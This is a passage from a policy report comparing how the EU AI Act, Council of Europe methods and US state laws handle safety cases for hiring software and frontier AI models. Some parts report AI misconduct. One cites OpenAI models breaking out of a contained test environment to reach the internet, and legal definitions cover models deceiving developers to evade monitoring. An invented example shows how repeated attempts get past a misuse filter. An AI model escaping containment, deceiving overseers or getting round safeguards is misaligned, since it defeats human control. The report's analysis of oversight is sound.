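The Omnibus also reduces overlap with product law. The Commission may limit certain duties under the AI Act where a product law provides equivalent protection (Council of the European Union, 2026). A separate arrangement for machinery goes further.

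If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It may do so when standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline, or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. These specifications create the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

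A provider with neither standards nor specifications to follow has to explain how else its system meets the requirements. The makers of the ranking software would have to explain why their data are representative enough and why their bias tests are the right ones. That explanation would make up much of a safety case, though the Act does not call it one. Once a standard exists, the provider could replace some of its reasoning with a reference to it.

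### Why the existing ISO standards were not enough

The committee could have saved time by adopting international standards. One option was ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) called it and related ISO/IEC work strong candidates for adoption because they fit an established certification system.

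The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, disagreed in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It found existing international work useful as a reference but identified several mismatches with the Act. One is that ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act concerns harm to people. Under the ISO definition, the provider of the ranking software would count a lawsuit as a risk, while the Act is concerned with the rejected applicant's loss of a job. If few applicants discover the bias, the risk of a lawsuit may be small even though the risk to applicants is large.

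The existing standards also deal mainly with how an organisation works, while the Act sets requirements for each system. A company could have well-run procedures for reviewing bias and still sell biased software. The research centre therefore wanted standards that cover the product through its whole life and set requirements clear and specific enough to verify.

This is a sound reason to reject ISO/IEC 42001 as the main route to compliance. The standard lets each company set its own objectives, so it is hard to describe ranking software that would fail because of its results. But it is difficult to write specific requirements in a single set of standards that covers hiring software, exam marking and medical devices. For example, a maximum gap in shortlisting rates between groups is more specific than "test for bias", which applies to many systems, but it can only be used for hiring.

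### Value judgements by committee

Setting a maximum gap in shortlisting would also be a political decision. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies. These bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, and consumer and civil society groups had little influence in them. The European Parliament could not veto a standard, yet the presumption of conformity would give standards considerable legal force.

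Later evidence supports the concern about who takes part in writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Software company employees can write fair standards, but job applicants have no comparable group of paid experts to send to the committee.

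Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, as defenders point out, but a small company will rarely give up a presumption of conformity that saves it from arguing that its system complies. Defenders' stronger argument is that public bodies retain some control. The Commission assesses each standard before citing it, member states and the Parliament can object, and Article 41 lets the Commission act if a standard neglects fundamental rights. In 2024 the EU's highest court also ruled that people have a right to free access to certain harmonised standards, because these form part of EU law. These controls would be less effective against a standard that never states an acceptance criterion than against one with an obvious defect.

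The speaker in the SCSC Newsletter replied that more experts should join the work rather than criticise it "from the sidelines". More experts would help with a shortage of technical knowledge, but adding them does not answer the objection that experts have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Participation also takes years of largely unpaid meetings.

*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts many of the criticisms but argues that AI standards should take fundamental rights into account, since the risks the standards are meant to reduce include violations of those rights. If a committee avoids value judgements by telling each provider to set its own criteria, the result is worse in one respect, because each provider then makes those judgements in private and profits from being lenient.

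Legislators, or the Commission under their supervision, should decide how much harm is tolerable, as with injuries from warehouse robots. They could decide which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable, and leave the committee to define the measures, including how to count qualified applicants who were not shortlisted. For hiring, they could start from existing discrimination law, although EU courts have usually judged indirect discrimination case by case, without a fixed numerical threshold.

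### The Council of Europe's assurance case for human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, considered making this kind of argument explicit while preparing a treaty on AI. In September 2021, Leslie and colleagues submitted a proposal for developers to finish with a "Human Rights, Democracy, and Rule of Law Assurance Case", which would extend the safety case to goals such as fairness and accountability.

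The developer of the ranking software might start with the goal of fairness, decide which properties the software needs to meet it, such as similar error rates for men and women, and collect evidence that the software has them. Applicants and other affected people would take part in the assessment and could read the resulting argument. Results from an earlier questionnaire would show the developer which rights are most at risk and how much effort is recommended.

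The method was meant to be proportionate, but it was not short. The template for the preliminary questionnaire alone took up about 130 pages.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks from AI, but it does not require an assurance case. In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted a separate, non-binding method called HUDERIA. It kept the preliminary risk analysis, the involvement of affected people, the impact assessment and the plan for reducing harm from an earlier proposal, but left out the assurance case.

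A government can therefore follow the method in full without asking any developer to argue that the plan worked. The impact assessment might record that career gaps put women at a disadvantage, and the plan might require the developer to remove those gaps from the data. But the software could still infer a gap from the dates of each job. An assurance case would require the developer to claim that removing the gaps solved the problem and to support that claim with evidence.

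### What one more article would change

If the AI Act were amended to require providers to produce, before sale, a safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable, most of the new requirement would duplicate existing duties.

| Part of the safety case | What the Act already requires | What the new article would add |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing |
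| Acceptance criterion | Test thresholds, which the provider sets in advance | Nothing, unless the article names one |
| Sub-claims | The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 | Nothing |
| Reasoning steps | Reasons for the main design choices and metrics | An argument from the measures and test results to acceptable risk |
| Assumptions | Those behind the main design choices | Those behind the whole argument |
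| Evidence | Test reports and descriptions of the data | Nothing |
| Review | The provider, for most Annex III systems | Nothing |

With the two additions, the provider would have to state that its argument depends on recruiters reading applications near the bottom of the list. An employer with 5,000 applicants and two recruiters could then see that the assumption is false. Under the present rules, the provider could describe the override button without mentioning how much time people need to use it.

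But the new article would not require the provider to use the third measure in the table. The provider could argue that equal shortlisting rates are the usual test of fairness, and that 0.82 is above the usual threshold. Annex IV already requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate, so the safety case might just repeat that explanation.

A case study by Lee and colleagues shows how much such choices can matter. They built a safety case for a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts. No correct scores existed, so they measured how often the two reviewers' scores were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people, against a preset limit of 5%. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

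Because the argument is clearly laid out, its weaknesses are easy to find. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Agreement does not show that the scores are fair, because an AI that shares the human reviewer's bias will agree with that reviewer. With a limit of 2%, both arrangements would have failed. A sceptical reviewer could raise all three points within an hour, but under internal control nobody outside the company has to read the document before sale.

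The safety case format also doesn't guarantee a clear criterion. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases often contain claims that a system is no worse than some baseline, without defining a threshold or establishing that the baseline is safe. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, which Article 9 already expects of providers.

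The added article would do more for systems that an outside body assesses. An assessor deciding whether to certify a product benefits from seeing the whole argument in one place, and can reject it. *The Need for Systematic Approaches in Risk Assessment of Safety-Critical AI-Applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of two German federal agencies and Fraunhofer IESE, examines how far safety cases can support the assessment of AI in industrial machines.

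For hiring software, two smaller changes would probably achieve more than the new article. Legislators could amend Annex IV so that the provider must state its criterion for acceptable risk, who chose it, and how the software performs on measures that a standard prescribes. The Commission could also require notified bodies to assess such software, which Article 43 already allows it to do without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. How well internal control works will be hard to answer until the duties have applied for a while. Capacity will depend on how many people can judge an argument about discrimination as competently as they can inspect a machine.

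## Laws now in force for frontier models

The largest AI developers already have to write some of what a safety case contains. In the EU, a developer that signs the official Code of Practice must justify why the risks from each of its most capable models are acceptable. California requires less. A developer there must publish its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework or lying about it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

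All these laws let a developer release a model without waiting for a regulator to accept its reasoning. An offshore operator in British waters must wait for the regulator's acceptance before starting up a platform.

### The EU's model report

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Article does not state how safe the model has to be.

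Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025 to fill in the detail, and developers can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

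A signatory writes a framework that covers the whole company, including how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Before it puts a model on the EU market, it also sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to METR, the developer must do the following in the report:

- describe the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation
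- document how it identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks
- describe any part that independent evaluators played
- set out the safety and security measures
- justify why the systemic risks are acceptable

The last item brings the report close to a safety case. The Code also requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which correspond to the assumptions in a safety case.

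In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals might use it to break into hospital networks. The part of the model report on cyberattacks could amount to this:

- Top-level claim: the risk of cyberattacks that the model adds is acceptable.
  - Reasoning step: the risk is acceptable if the model is below the developer's danger tier, a filter stops misuse, and nobody can steal the model.
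  - Sub-claim on capability: the model is below the danger tier.
    - Acceptance criterion: it breaks into fewer than 20 of 50 simulated company networks.
    - Evidence: it broke into 12.
  - Sub-claim on misuse: the filter stops people from using the model for attacks.
    - Evidence: outside testers got past the filter in 3 of 500 attempts.
  - Sub-claim on theft: criminals cannot copy the model and run it without the filter.
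    - Evidence: a security firm tried to steal it for a month and failed.

A reviewer at the AI Office could notice within minutes that this argument overlooks repeated attempts. A failure rate of 3 in 500 is 0.6%, so if each attempt has the same independent chance, a criminal who tries 120 times has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.994¹²⁰) of getting past the filter at least once. The developer needs another sub-claim, perhaps that it closes an account after a few blocked requests and that criminals can't easily open new ones.

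The limit of 20 networks is harder to challenge because the developer sets it. The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers with a safety margin and to justify them, but it does not specify a number. A competitor with a limit of 10 would have to treat the same model as dangerous. A developer could also keep the limit at 20 and test the model on simulated networks that are harder to break into.

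Outsiders scrutinize the evidence more than the argument. METR explains that signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days, and their access may include a version of the model with few safeguards. They can therefore check the company's claim that its model broke into only 12 networks, but nobody outside the company has to agree before release that 12 is acceptable.

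The Commission can reject a developer's safety argument afterwards. Signatories have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Under the Act it can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download.

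### One mechanism in three American states

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital might fall outside this definition if criminals closely steered the model through it.

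California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

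New York's law is in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act. Illinois's law is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the Illinois penalties in its summary, *Illinois SB 315*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
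|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
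| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties in court. They are small for the companies they apply to. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York's statement identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement includes nothing about whether the developer's model could cause serious harm.

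None of the three laws requires a safety case. The framework covers the company as a whole. The transparency report covers one model, but the developer only has to summarise what it did and found. For the model in the example, the developer might write that it had tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the company's threshold. A reader would not learn that the threshold was 20 networks unless the framework included that figure.

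### A weak framework that complies

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". The bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Here is how a developer that wanted to promise as little as possible might deal with five of the ten topics:

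| Topic | What the framework says |
|---|---|
| Standards | We review relevant standards every year and adopt those we find useful. |
| Danger threshold | A model is dangerous if it can cause $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack without human help. |
| Safeguards | If a model crosses the threshold, our safety team applies the safeguards it considers suitable. |
| Outside assessors | We use them when we believe they would add value. |
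| Decision to release | The chief executive reads the safety team's assessment first. |

This developer could release a model that breaks into 45 of 50 simulated networks and still comply with SB 53 by saying that no test had shown $1 billion in damage and publishing a truthful summary. California's attorney general might argue that the company had not really defined a threshold, since nobody can test for $1 billion in damage. But the statute only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" defining one.

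SB 53 is therefore generic about how safe a model must be but specific about disclosure. A developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework, omits a required topic, ignores its own rules or lies about them. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly rates the Act "vague" on safety, partly because the Act never prohibits deployment, and "partial" on transparency.

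New York's wording would rule out some of this framework, because a sentence about "suitable" safeguards hardly describes in detail how the developer handles them. The developer would have to list the filters, account checks and staff involved. It could still keep a threshold that no model reaches, as long as it described that threshold in detail.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have applied to the model itself. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm note, that version would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a top-level claim in law, similar to the one in the SELF DRIVE bill.

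Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. The amending bill is more specific about what developers must publish, but it does not contain the ban on unreasonable risk or any other limit on risk. Hochul's objection has some merit, since "unreasonable" gives a developer little guidance, but legislators could have addressed it by adding an acceptance criterion.

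The EU's rules do better on this test. The developer would have to justify its billion-dollar threshold to the AI Office, which could find the justification inadequate and order changes. The outcome would depend on how strict the AI Office is, because the Code sets no figure.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 OpenAI was accused of breaking its own written promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each tier had its own safeguards.

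OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview and then in full, and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of the three releases. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

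If the accusation is right, SB 53 worked in one respect. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, could notice that something was missing by comparing two public documents, without access to OpenAI's models or staff. It would have had a much harder time finding a problem if OpenAI had published a low tier for loss of control based on a poor test. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the law's limits, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

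The dispute also gives other developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI is open to this accusation because it committed to tiers, while the developer with the five weak sentences could never face a similar one. Lawyers reviewing the next framework will probably look for commitments to remove. New York's requirement for detail discourages this, but SB 53 has no similar requirement.

A developer can also loosen a commitment in its framework before releasing a model that would have violated it. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. Read literally, the law allows a developer to raise its limit from 20 networks to 30 on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that breaks into 25, and publish the new limit a month later. Legislators could prevent this by having changes take effect only once they are published.

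Incident reports are supposed to reveal dangers that a framework missed, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 leaves out many near misses. In July 2026, as Nolan and Forlini recount, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

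A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a near miss, such as an escape that injured nobody. The EU's Code is broader, since signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it injures nobody. The states differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days for most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

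Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028 the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises.

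The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An audit like this should reveal missing risk tiers, and it could also reveal breaches that an outsider cannot see, such as a safety team never running the tests it described. But METR reads the law as requiring an audit of procedure only, because nothing in it directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The developer with the billion-dollar threshold could therefore pass every year. Audits of British military safety cases had the same weakness.

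Even a procedural audit was hard to get through a legislature. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The first version of the RAISE Act also included it, but it was removed after fierce opposition. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

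### Why leave the bar to developers?

Defenders of this design think nobody knows enough yet to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If one developer publishes that it tests models on 50 networks and another uses five, researchers can ask the second company why. Testing practices may then improve without a new law, and legislators will know more when they write one.

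SB 53 offers some support for this view. One of the few technical figures in it is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Act requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definition that contains it. A statutory limit of 20 networks would probably need updating much sooner. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS writes that companies' voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate such a model. Legislators would probably not have anticipated it a year earlier either.

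Lawfare, an American site on law and security, notes that SB 53 makes mandatory the best practices that a few developers, such as Anthropic, already followed, and requires transparency from those that did not. The law may change little for Anthropic, but the company can no longer quietly drop these practices.

These are good reasons to keep test scores out of statutes, but weaker reasons to leave out the top-level claim, which is a judgement about values. The three states have already made part of that judgement by deciding that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophe, but they have not decided what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

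Developers could comply with all three state laws while accepting very different levels of risk. If five developers each accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If each accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 0.5%. Both groups could comply. Nobody can measure such probabilities well at present, so a numerical limit would be hard to enforce. But a developer that had to argue for a figure would at least reveal how much risk it thought it was accepting.

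### How much California can verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, laid the groundwork for SB 53. The report based its principles on the motto "trust but verify" and warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes that warning in its critique *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The California report cited tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, as an example and concluded that independent verification was necessary.

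*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, is the fullest study of how to carry out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

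On verification, Carnegie mainly recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and check developers' claims. Singer and colleagues also want the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. On standards, they say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, and that this choice will shape how it manages risks for years. They consider SB 53 a first step and think others should follow.

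SB 53 so far provides few ways to verify what developers say about safety. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. The attorney general can sue. But the law gives neither office express power to test a model or to reject a developer's framework as too weak.

Employees may be the state's best check on developers. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Unlike most of the engineers who worked on the Nimrod, these employees can read the company's framework and compare it with what they see at work. They can help less when the company follows a weak framework, unless the danger itself is serious enough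 to report.

California laws signed in September create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI had asked the month before for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The registry should make competent auditors easier to find, but it does not oblige developers to hire one.

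Finding enough experts will be difficult because California is competing for them with the companies it has to check. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's Office of Emergency Services.

New York may be able to require more without passing another law. The bill lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, including further reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could require every developer to publish the reasons for its danger thresholds and the test results for each model. It probably could not use that power to set a maximum level of risk. But to defend its billion-dollar threshold in public, a developer would have to write much of the justification that the EU's AI Office receives in private.

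## Proposals to require safety cases for frontier models

Under current laws, a developer can release a frontier model before anyone outside the company has accepted its safety reasoning. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues described a stricter arrangement, in which a regulator uses a safety case to judge whether a model is safe enough. They asked governments only to consider it, because they thought the methods were still immature. Newer proposals from politicians and companies would also restrict dangerous models, but most don't require the developer to argue that its model is safe.

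### Why a safety case suits an unsettled technology

Specific rules work well when experts know which measures reduce a risk and legislators can change the rules quickly. Buhl and colleagues think neither condition is likely to hold for frontier AI. The models are new, change fast and have many uses, and even their developers do not understand how they work inside. A compulsory test could soon be out of date, and developers would have little reason to invent a better one. Anthropic released three new versions of its own safety framework between 29 April and 8 July 2026, which is faster than legislatures revise laws.

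A safety case makes the developer responsible for choosing tests and safeguards, and the developer usually knows more about the model than the regulator does. The regulator assumes the model is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

The lightest way for regulators to use safety cases is to require developers to submit them, without giving the regulator power to block a model. Officials could then practise reading safety cases before much depended on their judgement, and ask for stronger powers if the models turned out to be dangerous. After an accident, a regulator could use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent. The strictest use is to require the regulator to accept the safety case before a model is released, similar to Britain's rules for offshore oil and gas installations. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that, as more capable models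 appear, regulators could turn the best practices they have seen into ordinary rules for models that are no longer the most capable.

Some proponents concede that safety cases have drawbacks compared with rules. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the regulator reviewed it properly. Two similar developers may get different verdicts. A regulator that relies on its own judgement also has more room to do a company favours, although companies may find it easier to lobby the people who write rules. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help with all of these problems.

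### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The simplest safety case for a frontier model argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument. For illustration, they call a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. The developer draws a red line for each dangerous capability and tries to show that the model has not crossed it. The tree below follows their sketch, with an invented trial as the main evidence:

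- Top-level claim: the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
  - Reasoning step: a model below every red line cannot contribute enough to such an event to matter.
  - Sub-claim on dangers: the developer has identified every capability that could lead to such an event, including help with biological weapons.
    - Evidence: a report on how it searched for risks, which outside experts checked.
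  - Sub-claim on red lines: each red line is low enough.
    - Evidence: the judgement of named experts.
  - Sub-claim on biology: the model does not help untrained people with laboratory work.
    - Evidence: in a trial with harmless materials, 3 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 2 of 50 with only a search engine.
    - Evidence: a report by outside testers who tried to get dangerous help from the model.
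  - Sub-claim on the coming year: better prompts and tools will not push the model over a red line.
    - Assumption: the developer adds no more than 10% to the computing it used for the original training.
    - Evidence: a forecast based on past improvements.

The trial is too small. With three successes against two, the model might make no difference, or it might double the success rate and the developer was lucky. The developer would need about 550 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%. That is expensive, but a rich company can afford it.

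The sub-claim on red lines is much weaker, and no trial can fix it. Suppose 100 people a year try to use the model to cause such an event. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10 million, each attempt must have less than a 1 in a billion chance of success. Even if none of the 50 novices had succeeded, the trial would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 6%. To justify a rate almost 60 million times lower, the experts have to rely on things the trial did not measure, such as how many people would give up, get caught or fail at a later stage. A reviewer has no good way to check whether the experts are right about these.

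A regulator might therefore prefer a top-level claim that is less exact but easier to test. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use such substitutes, such as limits on capabilities, and to move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improve. The drawback is that someone else then has to justify the limit, and given current knowledge, the regulator would be guessing too.

They also expected this kind of argument to stop working as models became more capable. This has started to happen for cyberattacks, now that OpenAI has rated its GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, but in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no established way to support that argument. Users had easily got round safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. A legal duty to make a safety case would therefore be easiest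 to meet for less capable models, where it is least needed.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California came close to requiring safety cases in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models write a safety and security protocol before training them. In the July version, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

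Reasonable assurance requires confidence in the result, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaves. The company that tested 50 novices might have taken reasonable care if nobody had ever run a larger trial, but it could not have given reasonable assurance about biology, because its trial could not rule out a doubling. In Adler and Klaes's terms, the amendment kept something like the effort claim and dropped the rate claim.

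Courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries, so defenders of the change could argue that developers would have a better idea of what the law requires of them. But courts judge care partly by what others in the industry do, so if every developer runs trials that are too small, a court may accept a small trial as careful.

The same amendments mostly limited civil penalties to cases where harm had already happened or was imminent. That probably mattered more than the change of wording, because a safety case is meant to stop a dangerous release before it happens. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

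### Who would decide how much risk is acceptable

In *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute can test new models before release only if developers cooperate.

The committee lists ten gaps in the British arrangements. Four of them describe most of what a safety case regime would supply:

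- Nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.
- Developers need not provide evidence of safety before release.
- Nobody independently verifies their safety claims.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The report's summary does not mention safety cases. Without a safety case, a verifier could confirm that 3 of 50 novices succeeded, but nobody would have to explain why that result means a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely.

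Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has so far been less specific. On 30 November he gave MPs four principles for AI, which Liam Byrne (2026) reproduces in the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively. The principles do not specify who decides what counts as effective. The committee Byrne chairs wants the government to decide.

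Even a strict British law would have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and that models with published weights are hard to control after release.

Anthropic's draft for a US law includes a threshold that limits when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), officials could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, DC, could order the halt.

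The same evidence can lead to different outcomes depending on who has to prove what. Suppose officials are worried about the model from the trial but cannot show that it helps novices, let alone that a disaster is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale. If the developer had to make a safety case, it could not rule out that the model helps novices, so a strict regulator would keep the model off the market.

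"Imminent" is also a poor test for this danger. Someone might need months to turn a model's advice into a weapon. By the time the threat was imminent, they would already have the advice, so halting the model would achieve little.

The draft relies on independent evaluators to notice the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post based on Politico's story, describes how this would work. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers and their models periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop developers from paying extra for a good verdict, but they might still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

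AI safety advocates heavily criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill associated with the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is plausible, because officials who might now try other legal grounds would have to meet the new threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

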